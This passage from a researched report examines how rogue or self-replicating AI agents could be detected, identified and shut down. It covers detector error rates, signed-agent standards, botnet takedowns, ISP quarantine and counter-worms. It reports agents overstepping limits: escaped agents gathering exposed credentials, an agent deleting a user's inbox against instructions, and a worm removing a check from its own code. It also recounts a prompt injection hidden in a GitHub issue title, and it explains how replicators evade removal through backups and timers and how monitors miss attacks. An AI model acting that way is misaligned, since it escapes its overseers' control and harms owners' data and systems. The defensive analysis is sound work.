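| 0.01% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.0001%, or one in a million | 990 | 10 | 99% |

In general, if *r* is recall, *b* the share of agents that are hostile and *f* the false-positive rate,

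precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The base rate *b* is one in 10,000, so precision is high only if the false-positive rate *f* is much smaller than that. Better recall barely improves precision. A detector that caught all 1,000 hostile agents but kept the 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 1%.

The formula also shows why precision in a laboratory test can be misleading. One of Choudhary and colleagues' detectors recognised agents with 99.4% precision in a test where a third of the sessions came from agents. With the same error rates, its precision would fall to about 25% on a website where one visitor in 1,000 was an agent.

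A false-positive rate of one in a million would also be very hard to prove. If a detector makes no mistakes on *n* harmless agents, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The developers would therefore need to test about three million harmless agents without one mistake, and they would need to know that all of them were harmless.

A hunter could have people check each flagged agent before acting against it. At ten minutes per case, the 100,980 flags in the example would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight people working for a year. A government could afford that once, but it would have to start again with the next scan, and it couldn't wait a year for the results if a hostile agent was copying itself.

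Searching fewer agents would reduce these mistakes. Suppose investigators start from an attack and trace its traffic to 1,000 agents, half of them hostile. The detector with the 1% false-positive rate would flag 495 hostile agents and five harmless ones, a precision of 99%. Harmless agents in this group would probably resemble the hostile ones more than most harmless agents do, so the false-positive rate might be higher, but even at 10%, precision would be about 91%. The decoys and company records described earlier can provide such leads, which makes following up an attack much safer than scanning the whole internet.

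### What daily scans would add

The figures so far are for a single scan, but a hunter would want to repeat it because new agents appear all the time. If the false-positive rate is 0.01% and errors are independent from day to day, a harmless agent's chance of getting through a year of daily scans is 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 96.4%. The hunter would hit the other 3.6% of harmless agents within the year, or about 358,000 in the example. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the hunter would hit 97% of harmless agents, and at one in a million, about 3,600 agents.

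Real errors would be correlated. A detector may flag the same few agents every day because their setup is unusual. The number of agents hit by mistake would then stay closer to 1,000, and the hunter could exempt those agents once their owners complained. An exemption helps only if the agents and their owners' data survive the first mistake.

Worse, an update to a harness that millions of agents share could change how they type or connect and make a detector flag all of them on the same day. A hunter with an average daily false-positive rate of 0.01% could make no mistakes for 16 years and then erase six million agents in one day. Testing the detector on agents from before the update would not reveal the problem.

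### Wanted and unwanted copies of the same software

All these calculations depend on someone being able to say which agents are hostile, and people often disagree about that. A shopper may want an agent to compare prices every hour, while the shop regards the same visits as theft of its data. DataDome classed 70.9% of bad-bot traffic as web scraping, in which programs copy information from pages. Some of those programs may well harm a business, but few people would want an international hunt for them.

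Crawlers that collect training data are just as disputed. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that training accounted for 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026. Since 2025 Cloudflare has blocked these crawlers by default on newly added domains, but domain owners can let them in, so the same crawler can be allowed on one website and blocked on another.

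Whether software on a personal computer is legitimate can depend on how it was installed. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on users of Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by submitting a report. On 28 January 2026 an attacker submitted one whose title looked like a complaint about performance but contained an instruction to install a software package. The attacker then used several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into Cline's official update. The update installed OpenClaw on thousands of systems, with full access to the machine and without the owners' consent.

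Many people install OpenClaw, an open-source harness, on purpose. A hunter who recognised it by its files or connections could not tell those copies from the ones that the Cline update put on victims' computers, and erasing every copy would have removed both. An installation record could show which copies arrived with the update. Somebody with access to the computer could check that record, but a network operator could not.

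A hijacked agent makes the problem harder, because a single copy can work for its owner and an attacker at the same time. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. An attacker could use such a page to read the agent's passwords, insert messages into its owner's conversations and change the replies the owner sees. The attacker could also copy data out through services the agent already used, which would look like normal traffic to an outside observer.

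Some agents do serious damage with no attacker involved. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told her OpenClaw agent to ask before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Meanwhile, the agent was acting against its user's instructions, as a rogue agent does. Yue needed a way to stop the agent, but a hunter that erased her computer's files to do so would have made matters worse.

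### When defenders hit bystanders

In June 2014 Microsoft tried to disrupt two families of malware that used No-IP, a service that gives home computers and small servers a fixed name on the internet. A US court let Microsoft take control of more than 20 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft meant to block only the roughly 18,000 names under them that it had identified as malicious, but its servers couldn't handle the traffic, and legitimate names stopped working too. No-IP's owner said the outage affected about four million names belonging to 1.8 million customers, or more than 200 names for each one on Microsoft's list. A more accurate list would have made little difference, because the outage came from the overloaded servers.

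An AI hunter could also disable legitimate services without choosing a wrong target, if its own software failed as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024. CrowdStrike is a security company whose program runs with deep access to its customers' computers, and an AI hunter installed on millions of computers would need similar access. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out an update meant to help the program recognise a new attack technique. The update made the program look for a 21st value in a list of 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and staff had to repair many of the machines one by one.

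Anti-piracy measures in Spain and Italy have blocked legitimate websites that shared a network address with pirate sites. A Spanish court order of December 2024 allowed the football league LaLiga to have internet providers block addresses used for illegal streams. LaLiga has spoken of blocking around 3,000 addresses on a match weekend. Some of the blocked addresses belonged to Cloudflare, which can serve thousands of unrelated websites from a single address, so shops and software services became unreachable in Spain during football matches.

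Italy's Piracy Shield gives internet providers 30 minutes to block an address or domain after a report, which leaves little time to check for mistakes. In October 2024 it blocked a domain that Google Drive uses for downloads, and many Italians couldn't access their files for hours. Researchers later found hundreds of legitimate websites behind addresses that the system had blocked. Agents in the cloud are exposed to the same sort of error, since thousands of them may reach the internet through a few shared addresses.

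Antivirus software is a more encouraging precedent. It has removed files from hundreds of millions of computers for decades, and most people never notice a mistake. This is largely because it looks for exact copies of known malicious files and quarantines suspicious files instead of deleting them, so the owner can restore them. A hunter could use the same methods against a known replicator if every copy used the same distinctive harness. The false-positive rate might then be below one in a million, but it would rise if the replicator rewrote its harness or used a common one such as OpenClaw.

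Even antivirus companies sometimes treat legitimate software as malware. In April 2010 a McAfee update wrongly flagged a core Windows XP file as a virus, and computers in offices and hospitals around the world kept restarting. Their owners could repair them because the file was identical on every machine and easy to replace. An agent's memory is different for every owner, so if a hunter erased it, the owner couldn't replace it with someone else's copy.

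### How a signed agent proves who runs it

A hunter would make fewer mistakes if harmless agents could identify themselves. Most bots already give a name in their headers, but anyone can copy it. *Cloudflare* (Manic, 2026), a column for Search Engine Journal, reports that what looked like the largest AI crawler on Manic's website was a program looking for passwords under a nonprofit's name. Anyone who hunted that crawler by name would have gone after the nonprofit.

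A signed agent uses a cryptographic signature to prove which operator it belongs to. Meunier and Major (2026), who work for Cloudflare and Google, describe the main method, Web Bot Auth, in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

Suppose a company runs the café's ordering agent as a service. It creates two matching keys. The private key makes signatures and stays secret, while the public key can only check them, so the company publishes it at a fixed place on its website. When the agent asks for the coffee supplier's price page, the following happens:

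1. The company's software puts together a short text with the supplier's domain, the web address of the company's public keys, the time of signing, an expiry time and a code that identifies the key.
2. It calculates a signature from this text with the private key and sends the signature along with the request.
3. The supplier's server fetches the company's public keys, unless it has a recent copy, and selects the right one.
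4. The server puts the same text together from the request and checks the signature against it. If anything in the text has changed, the check fails.

The supplier now knows that the request's signature matches a key the company publishes. It can allow, limit or block every request signed under that company's web address, even if the agent moves to another network. An impostor can copy the company's name but can't make a valid signature without the private key.

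Meunier and Major recommend that a signature expire within 24 hours. The simplest form covers the supplier's domain but not the page or the contents of an order, so somebody who intercepted it could attach it to a different request to the same website until it expired. An operator can prevent much of this by signing more of the request. Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, was worried about the method's security and proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy would not work on any other connection.

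Several large companies were using the method before the IETF working group adopted its first draft in September 2026. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent, and Amazon's browser service for agents signs requests by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which deliver or protect other companies' websites, check the signatures. But Lumar calls the method "still niche on the open web".

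Cloudflare keeps two lists that treat the operator's responsibility differently, and its *The age of agents* illustrates the difference with its own products. Its URL Scanner qualifies as a "verified bot" because the team that owns it decides what it does. The browser service that the scanner runs on does not qualify, because other customers can direct it to do other things. Signatures from such a service identify the platform, not the customer, so a criminal who rented an agent from a respectable platform that signs requests by default would send requests with valid signatures.

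### What signatures can't settle

A valid signature doesn't show that an agent is safe, because a hijacked agent can still sign its requests. Meunier and Major stress that a signature doesn't prove that the agent is benign or has permission for what it is doing. An operator with a bad reputation can also switch to a new web address. Xu and Li add that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, so the signature doesn't prove that a language model is involved.

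The draft provides no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove it from its website, but servers that have saved a copy will keep accepting it until that copy is due for renewal, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. Until then, the thief could sign requests in the operator's name. A hunter might then spare the thief because the signatures are valid, or attack the operator because its name is on the requests.

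The larger problem is that most harmless agents don't sign. Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature isn't evidence of anything. Treating unsigned agents as suspects would help much only if nearly all harmless agents signed. Suppose that in the earlier example the hunter spares every signed agent, no hostile agents sign, and 60% of harmless agents do. Four million harmless agents remain in the search. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, precision rises from 50% to 71%, and the hunter still hits 400 harmless agents per scan. If 99% of harmless agents signed, precision would reach 99%. The remaining 1% would probably include many hobbyists who run an agent on their own computer and have no website where they can publish a key. Hostile operators would also have a strong reason to start signing.

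A signature can fail to verify for innocent reasons. If an operator's website goes down, servers without a saved copy of its keys can't check any of its agents. Meunier and Major warn that such failures will tend to happen at the same time, and they forbid servers from discarding saved keys just because the website is unreachable. A hunter who treated every failed check as a sign of hostility could end up attacking all of an operator's customers because its website went down.

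A signature makes an agent recognisable wherever it goes, so a key that belonged to one person would let websites track that person. Meunier and Major therefore prefer keys that represent a company or a role. This protects individual users, but a hunter who sees the signature learns only which company runs the agent. The company would have to check its own records to find out which of its thousands of agents had misbehaved.

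More detailed agent IDs would name the individual agent, the person or company responsible for it and what the agent is allowed to do. Researchers have designed several. Xu and Li mention AgentDID, which gives an agent an identifier and digital certificates that others can check. Tang and Saadé propose records that let investigators trace an agent's identity and authority across systems, and permissions that can be revoked and depend on how the agent behaves. Such IDs would bring back the risk of tracking, particularly if every website could read them. An operator could reduce that risk by showing websites only a code that investigators with legal authority could match to a customer.

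The best use of an agent's ID is probably to contact its owner. The owner of a hijacked agent could confirm that something was wrong and save the agent's memory before anyone removed it. A service could also suspend the ID while it waited for an answer. If the suspicion proved wrong, the service could restore the ID within minutes, and the owner would have lost some time but no data. Suspending IDs would not affect a rogue agent that had none. If most services refused unidentified agents, a rogue agent without an ID could use fewer of them, but so could hobbyists who had not got round to signing their agents.

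## What does it take to shut an agent down and keep it down?

Stopping an agent that depends on other companies' services can take minutes once the right company knows about it. Keeping it down is harder, because the agent or its operator may open a new account, rent another server or start a backup. An agent that copies itself across hijacked devices would probably be the hardest to keep down, since defenders would have to remove copies faster than new ones appeared.

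### Accounts and passwords

The quickest way to act against a hosted agent is through its model account. The vendor can close an account quickly, but finding every account involved usually takes much longer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a suspected Chinese operation that used Claude Code. Anthropic spent about ten days working out how far the operation reached, and banned accounts as it found them.

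The operator can respond to a closed account by connecting the harness to another model or signing up under a new name. An agent might also steal access. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports a warning about replicators that carry no model and instead use stolen credentials for commercial AI services. Closing a stolen account also cuts off its rightful owner, who may be running a business on it.

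Such a replicator could be small enough to fit in an email. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay about this threat, says that about 50 kilobytes of text files set one OpenClaw agent apart from another. The essay predicts that the earliest replicators will call leading commercial models, which would give vendors a chance to stop them. Vendors couldn't stop the worm that Guan and colleagues built, because it ran an open-weight model on the computers it had captured. Vendor controls such as refusals, content filters and usage limits don't protect against it, according to iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM*.

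The next step is to cancel the agent's credentials. A mail company, a bank or a code-hosting site can each do this for its own service within minutes, though some temporary passes keep working until they expire. Any other program that uses the same password stops working too.

An agent whose credentials are revoked can look for others. Two days after OpenAI revoked the credentials its escaped agents had obtained, the agents had 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left publicly exposed. Revoking credentials one service at a time is therefore unlikely to stop an agent that can still reach the open internet.

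### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since set a deadline for stopping its own agents. Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning and page researchers and security staff if something looks dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the monitors may take up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an agent could keep working for an hour.

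OpenAI loses some research time by deciding quickly. Staff often can't work out what a large group of agents is doing in half an hour, so they will sometimes pause a harmless run. For an internal test this is a small loss, because they can resume the run later. The monitoring is a bigger burden, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers, according to an OpenAI estimate reported by SecurityWeek.

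The same rule would be harder to justify for customers' agents, because the customers would bear the consequences of OpenAI's caution. For example, a pause could leave a hospital's appointments half rescheduled.

OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. This would eliminate the half-hour in which a dangerous agent keeps working, but it would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm. With or without that person, shutdown depends on the monitor detecting the problem. Axios describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring in which half of 40 simulated attacks went unnoticed in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. OpenAI believes its current system would have paged staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from that incident, so they may do less well against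 a new kind of escape.

### Servers, money and chips

If the model runs on a rented server, the hosting company can suspend the server, which stops everything on it within minutes. If the agent has broken into another customer's server, the suspension also takes down that customer's website, so a careful company will want to check a complaint before acting.

An agent might use that time to move. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a test in which Palisade Research's agent went from the United States to Canada, Finland and India and left a working copy in each country. Each successful hop took about 50 minutes. At that pace, it could make nine more hops in an eight-hour working day while a hosting company considered a complaint about the first server. Palisade chose weak targets, so a real agent would probably be slower, but defenders would still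 need help in several countries to remove every copy.

Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges can stop an agent's payments. This works slowly, because a server or model account may run on prepaid credit for weeks before anyone notices that the card no longer works. Meanwhile, the agent can use another stolen card or earn money. TechRadar mentions that a replicator could sell its services on a freelancing site. Freezing a stolen card also inconveniences the cardholder until a replacement arrives. Stopping payments does not affect an agent that runs only on hijacked computers, because the owners of those computers pay for the electricity.

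In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. If a rogue agent occupied such chips, the licence issuer could stop it by letting the licences lapse, which would also stop any legitimate work on the same chips. Nobody has built this system. Parts of the technology exist, but engineers would have to protect them against tampering, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree on their use. Licences would presumably not cover the chips in cheap TV boxes, so they would do little about a replicator that ran on those.

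### Domain names and control servers

A botnet's operator needs a way to send orders to thousands of hijacked devices. In many botnets, each device looks up a domain name written into the malware to find the control server. Police can seize that server, or get the company that manages the domain name to point it at a police machine, which is called sinkholing. The devices then report to the police and get no more orders from the criminals. The preparation may take months, but the switch takes effect within hours. Innocent users who share the domain or server can lose service, as No-IP's customers did.

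Seizing a control server is less useful if the captured devices run their own model and choose their own actions. It would be more useful against the kind of AI botnet Michael Bailey expects, in which most devices run a small tool and get their instructions from elsewhere.

Botnet takedowns are the closest evidence for how a hunt for replicators would go. Four of them used different methods:

| Target and date | What the authorities did | Size | Machines cleaned | Did it return? |
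|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, January 2021 | Seized servers and sent out a file that later uninstalled the malware | About 1.6 million computers | Those that received the file; no exact count | Yes, within ten months |
| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | Took over a control server and sent a command to delete the malware | Thousands in the US, more abroad | About 4,258 in the US | Unclear |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, March 2026 | Seized domains and servers | More than 3 million devices | No figure announced | Unclear |
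| Sality, August 2026 | Sinkholed a network without a central server and seized domains | No figure announced | No figure announced | Unclear |

The Emotet botnet spread mainly through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. Police in eight countries took part in an operation to shut it down. They sent the infected computers a file that cut them off from the criminals at once and then uninstalled Emotet on 25 April 2021. In November, computers infected by another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet. The police had removed the old installations, but the criminals still had the program and a partner who could distribute it.

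The PlugX operation went more smoothly. PlugX was spying malware that a group working for the Chinese government had put on Windows computers. According to Courthouse News, the French security company Sekoia discovered a control server in September 2023, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024. The malware had a built-in command to delete itself. Help Net Security's *FBI removed PlugX malware from U.S. computers* (2025) reports that the FBI and its partners first tested this command to make sure it didn't affect the computers' legitimate functions. They then sent it to infected computers under a series of court warrants. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, they had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI conduct international operation*.

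The FBI removed PlugX malware from thousands of U.S. computers, and the owners learned of it only afterwards, through their internet providers. According to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*, the FBI feared the hackers would adapt if it warned people first.

The PlugX operation succeeded because the malware accepted commands from whoever controlled its server and had a built-in delete command. A rogue agent may have neither weakness. The operation also took about 16 months from the discovery of the server, whereas a replicator that doubled every three days could grow from one copy to a million in two months if it found enough machines.

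In March 2026 the authorities cut the communications of several botnets but left the malware on the infected devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets* describes seizures of domains and virtual servers, while police in Canada and Germany went after the operators. Twenty companies and other private organisations helped, including Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and PayPal. According to CyberScoop, Kimwolf, one of the botnets, had grown quickly after its operators learned to reach devices inside people's homes by misusing residential-proxy networks. Seizing a control server doesn't close that route, so another criminal could use it to hijack the same devices.

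Sality is the best comparison for a replicator with no central point to shut off. The botnet had been active since 2003, and its infected computers passed commands directly to one another. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the security company CrowdStrike worked with the authorities to sinkhole it. To do this, defenders typically add their own machines to the contact lists that infected computers keep, until the computers exchange messages mainly with those machines. So a botnet without a central server can still be vulnerable if its computers need to communicate. A model split across 15 TV boxes would have this weakness, but independent copies that each ran on one machine would not.

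Disrupting Sality's communications didn't clean the infected computers either. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infections, is working with internet providers and emergency response teams to find those computers and help their owners. The Justice Department announced both 2026 operations as they happened, so its announcements don't show whether the botnets stayed down.

Newer malware is better prepared for takedowns. The Hacker News' *TuxBot v3 Evolution Shows Signs of LLM-Assisted IoT Botnet Development* (2026) describes a botnet program with one main control channel and five alternatives. One alternative calculates new domain names, so defenders would have to predict and block those names as well. Another passes commands between infected devices and checks each command for the operator's cryptographic signature. Police sent PlugX a delete command, but they couldn't send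 one through this channel without the signing key, even if they captured a server. A language model helped write TuxBot, and several functions in the samples researchers examined didn't work, though a more capable agent would presumably test its own code.

### Quarantine by internet providers

When nobody can command the malware to delete itself, someone has to deal with each hijacked device individually. Its owner can unplug it but usually doesn't know anything is wrong. The manufacturer may be able to send an update, but many old devices no longer receive updates. Internet providers are often better placed to act because they know which customer uses an address and can restrict the connection. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 87% of infected household and similar devices were in broadband networks.

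An internet provider quarantines a customer by limiting the whole connection to a short list of approved websites. Anyone in the home who tries to open another page sees cleanup instructions instead, and the infected device can't attack anyone outside the home. Anthropic recommends this method against AI replicators too, according to TechRadar.

Çetin and colleagues studied 220 customers of an internet provider whose devices were infected with Mirai. When the provider quarantined and notified customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days. Emails alone had no observable effect compared with sending nothing. But 58% to 74% of infections disappeared even when customers weren't notified, so quarantine accounts for only part of the 92%.

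Mirai is easy to remove because it stays in a device's working memory, which a restart clears. Some of its successors survive a restart. Help Net Security's *New Mirai variants target routers and DVRs in parallel campaigns* (2026) describes one, Nexcorium, which sets up four separate ways to start itself again. A replicator could do the same. It would also have good reason to save its weights to permanent storage, since copying them again would take time. Far fewer infections would therefore probably disappear by themselves.

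When a provider quarantines a home because of one infected camera, everyone there loses most of the internet, including anyone who works from home or relies on an internet phone. Customers also have to work out which device is infected. Bouwmeester, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues watched 17 customers try to follow the recommended steps and found that the process had personal consequences for them. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* concludes that quarantine works but is costly for providers. However, many of the vulnerable devices are the providers' own routers, which a provider may be able to update without involving the customer.

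### How fast would defenders have to remove copies?

Suppose a replicator doubles every three days. This is roughly what would happen if each copy kept installing new ones at the fastest speed Anthropic estimated for its Gemma model on TV boxes, 71 hours. The number of copies then grows each day by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. If defenders remove a share *r* of the copies every day, the daily factor becomes

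1.26 × (1 − *r*).

The replicator shrinks only if this is below 1, which means that *r* must exceed 1 − 1/1.26, or about 21%. For a replicator that starts with 10,000 copies, the results are:

| Share removed each day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10% | It doubles every 5.5 days |
| 20% | It doubles every 88 days |
| 21% | It shrinks to a single copy in about 5.4 years |
| 25% | It shrinks to a single copy in about 5 months |
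| 50% | It shrinks to a single copy in about 20 days |

Small differences in the removal rate matter a great deal near the threshold. Defenders who removed 21% a day would be winning, but so slowly that the replicator would have years to adapt.

The share of copies defenders must remove to stop growth depends on how fast the replicator spreads. At 28 hours per doubling, Anthropic's fastest estimate for the smaller Qwen model, they would have to remove 45% of the copies a day. At 150 hours, the slowest estimate for Gemma, about 11% a day would be enough. If every copy could spread as fast as Palisade's agent did in its test, the number would double every 50 minutes, and defenders would have to remove more than 56% of the copies every hour. No botnet operation described here came close to that rate. Growth would slow as the replicator ran out of suitable machines, but by then there might be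 very many copies.

A single sweep has little lasting effect. If defenders remove 99% of 10,000 copies in one day and then stop, the remaining 100, doubling about every three days, will reach 10,000 again in about 20 days. Removing 99.9% would delay the recovery by only another ten days.

In the quarantine study, 92% of infections were cleared in 14 days, which is equivalent to removing about 16.5% a day. That would be too slow against this replicator if copies kept spreading until their owners removed them. But quarantine immediately stops a copy from spreading to other homes, even if the owner takes two weeks to clean the device. Its effectiveness therefore depends on how quickly providers identify infected customers. If they found and isolated a quarter of the active copies every day, the number of active copies would fall.

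This would have to happen nearly everywhere, because a high average removal rate can't eradicate a replicator that can still grow freely on some networks. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 copies are on networks whose providers remove half of them every day, and 1,000 are on networks whose providers do nothing. On the first day, defenders remove 45% of all copies, more than twice the threshold. But the 1,000 copies on the unprotected networks keep doubling and reach 10,000 in about ten days. Crossing a border was no harder for Palisade's agent than moving between machines in the same region, so a few countries with inactive providers could be enough for a replicator to survive.

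### Cleaning without patching

Even a fast removal campaign can fail if the cleaned devices remain vulnerable. Restarting a camera clears Mirai but leaves the password unchanged, so another infected device can infect it again. In Çetin and colleagues' laboratory, this happened within minutes. But among customers who had got rid of the infection, only 5% had another one in the following five months, and the researchers found no satisfactory explanation for the difference. The field result is encouraging, but it would be risky to rely on it against an agent that actively looked for the devices it had lost.

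Patching a device removes it from the pool of possible targets. If a replicator spends most of its time looking for vulnerable machines, patching half of them would double its search time. Its population would double every six days instead of three, and to stop it growing, defenders would have to remove only about 11% of the copies a day instead of 21%. Patching would slow a replicator on TV boxes less, because it would spend most of its time installing the model. In that case, patching would mainly limit how many boxes it could eventually reach.

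Many devices never get a patch. Help Net Security reports that "tuxnokill", another Mirai variant, broke into D-Link routers in 2026 through a flaw that had been public since March 2025. Manufacturers no longer support some of the devices that such malware targets, so people who own those devices can only replace them or disconnect them from the internet. Longer support, automatic updates and bans on default passwords, such as Britain's, would help in the long run but would do little to secure devices that people already own.

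Publishing a patch may also help an AI worm. The worm that Guan and colleagues built read public security advisories during the experiment and wrote working attacks on recently disclosed flaws. It could use the same advisories that owners needed for repairs, so owners who waited a few weeks to update were more exposed after an advisory than before it. The worm spread to an average of 20.4 of 33 machines in its seven-day runs. When some of its copies crashed on two types of system, it found the check in its own code that was causing the crash, removed it and tried again. A single technical trick for disabling a replicator might therefore stop working.

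Bailey told Engadget that owners should install updates, use good passwords and keep devices separate from one another. This advice is probably right for organisations with staff to follow it. For a household with a TV box whose manufacturer has gone out of business, the realistic advice may be to throw the box away.

### Copies that aren't running

The calculations above count only active copies. Deleting a replicator's model weights would gain little time, since it could download them again or get them from another device, as Tom's Hardware notes. A five-gigabyte file takes about 13 minutes to download at 50 megabits per second. The harness and memory are harder to replace if nobody else has them, but they may take up only a few kilobytes, and the replicator can store them in any email account or free file service.

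Suppose the replicator with 10,000 active copies also has 100 backups on machines where no copy is running. Defenders remove every active copy. If all the backups then start, the replicator is back to 10,000 copies in about 20 days, the same as if defenders had missed 1% of the active copies. Better agent detection wouldn't have prevented this, because an inactive file makes no connections and shows no behaviour.

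PlugX had a similar reserve, because the version the FBI removed could spread through USB sticks, and an infected stick in a drawer could bring it back long after the computer was cleaned. A timer could start an AI agent's backup, and so could an operator or another agent that notices the active copies have disappeared. Defenders can remove timers from the machines they know about, and police can arrest an operator, but they may never learn about a timer on a server the agent hasn't used yet.

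It would also take time to find out whether a hunt had succeeded. If one backup started after a perfect sweep, the replicator would need about 20 days to grow to 100 copies. Decoys and internet providers might not notice it before then, so two quiet weeks would be weak evidence that the hunt had worked. If the backup had a timer set for a year later, even six quiet months would not be enough.

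## Could AI hunters or counter-worms do the work?

Nobody has yet shown an AI hunter that works, though a program that spreads by itself could reach infected machines much faster than police or internet providers can. The counter-worms released in earlier decades did not wipe out their targets, and they clogged networks or ruined devices. A milder method is to plant text that makes an attacking agent stop. In the broadest test so far, the best texts halted just under half of the malicious agents, but most harmless agents that read them also failed their tasks.

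### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's RAND paper describes "digital vermin" alongside the hunter/killer AI. Both would copy themselves onto the machines a rogue AI was using. The hunter/killer AI would erase the rogue AI, while the vermin would fill the processors with useless calculations, leaving it little computing power. Vermeer credits the vermin idea to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, and compares it to introducing a pest into an ecosystem.

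| | Digital vermin | Hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Must break into machines and keep running there | The same |
| Winning | Must adapt itself to new systems and keep up with the rogue AI | Must disrupt, contain or erase an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power |
| Staying under control | Should ideally have a built-in kill switch | Must remain under human control or reliably share human aims |

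Vermeer expects the hacking skills to be available, because by then somebody would already have built a rogue AI with those skills. A kill switch is optional for the vermin, because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it to disable them. But vermin without a kill switch would be replicators that somebody would then have to eradicate.

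The vermin would also be a crude weapon. If they took nine tenths of a server's computing time, they would slow both the agent and the programs of the hospital or shop that owned the server to a tenth of their normal speed. The agent's files would survive, and it could return to full speed once the vermin were gone.

Control is a more serious problem for the hunter/killer AI. A rogue AI chooses its own targets, changes its methods and never waits for approval. A hunter would need similar freedom to keep up, but the more freedom it has, the fewer chances people have to correct it. Vermeer concludes that strength and control may be mutually exclusive. A second AI could supervise the hunter, but its restrictions might make the hunter too weak to win. Vermeer starts from tools whose developers have removed or restricted their ability to act independently, which is hard to reconcile with a hunter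 that breaks into machines around the world and adapts as it goes.

Vermeer also replies that the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from hijacked devices, while a government could give the hunter whole data centres. If computing power largely determines what an AI can do, a restricted hunter might still outmatch an unrestricted opponent.

This is plausible for a replicator on household devices, since even one as large as the Kimwolf botnet would have only about as much computing power as 40 data-centre chips. A government's extra chips would help the hunter plan and test its attacks, but the hunter would still need a way into each TV box. If the hunter ran its model in a data centre and sent only a small tool to each box, the rogue AI could try to cut the connection between them. The government's advantage would also shrink if the rogue AI used stolen accounts at model companies,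 because it would then have data-centre computing power too.

Vermeer considers AI tools more promising than a global internet shutdown or nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but still highly speculative. The closest real-world precedents are much simpler programs.

### Welchia against Blaster

On 11 August 2003 a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows, and it infected more than 100,000 computers within a week. A second worm, Welchia, appeared on 18 August and entered through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and searched for other computers to infect.

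To find them, Welchia sent short test messages to one address after another. Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* reports that the security company Symantec saw "severe disruptions" inside large companies' networks as a result. When many PCs in one company downloaded the patch at once, that traffic could also bring down the network, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*.

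The US Navy, one of Welchia's victims, had no Blaster infection to cure. It had kept Blaster out by updating its antivirus software, and was still testing Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused problems. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) describes how Welchia got in through the unpatched flaw and brought web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill. The antivirus software did not recognise Welchia, and thousands of machines were infected by the time an update arrived. The counter-worm overrode the Navy's reasonable caution about patches without accounting for it.

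In *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, a message to a security mailing list, the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003) called this case the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

Welchia deleted Blaster from machines it entered, but it probably contributed little to Blaster's decline. Before Welchia appeared, Blaster's activity had already started to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, then halved about every 12 hours for four days. Blaster was still spreading a year later. One monitoring network recorded about 106,000 infected addresses in a day at the peak, and up to 4,100 a day in the late summer of 2004. Most of the local networks with infections in 2004 had not shown up in the original outbreak, which suggests that Blaster kept reaching unpatched machines.

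Welchia itself was hard to remove. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, Brent Van Dussen (2004), who had tracked the worm's spread since August, estimated that people had cleaned only 20% to 30% of the machines it infected. The rest, according to Van Dussen, stayed infected until January 2004, when the worm reached its built-in expiry date and deleted itself as computers restarted. An expiry date would be a sensible minimum for any future counter-worm. Unlike a kill switch, it doesn't rely on a command that an enemy could forge, though an AI that can rewrite its own code might remove the date.

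### Hajime and BrickerBot against Mirai

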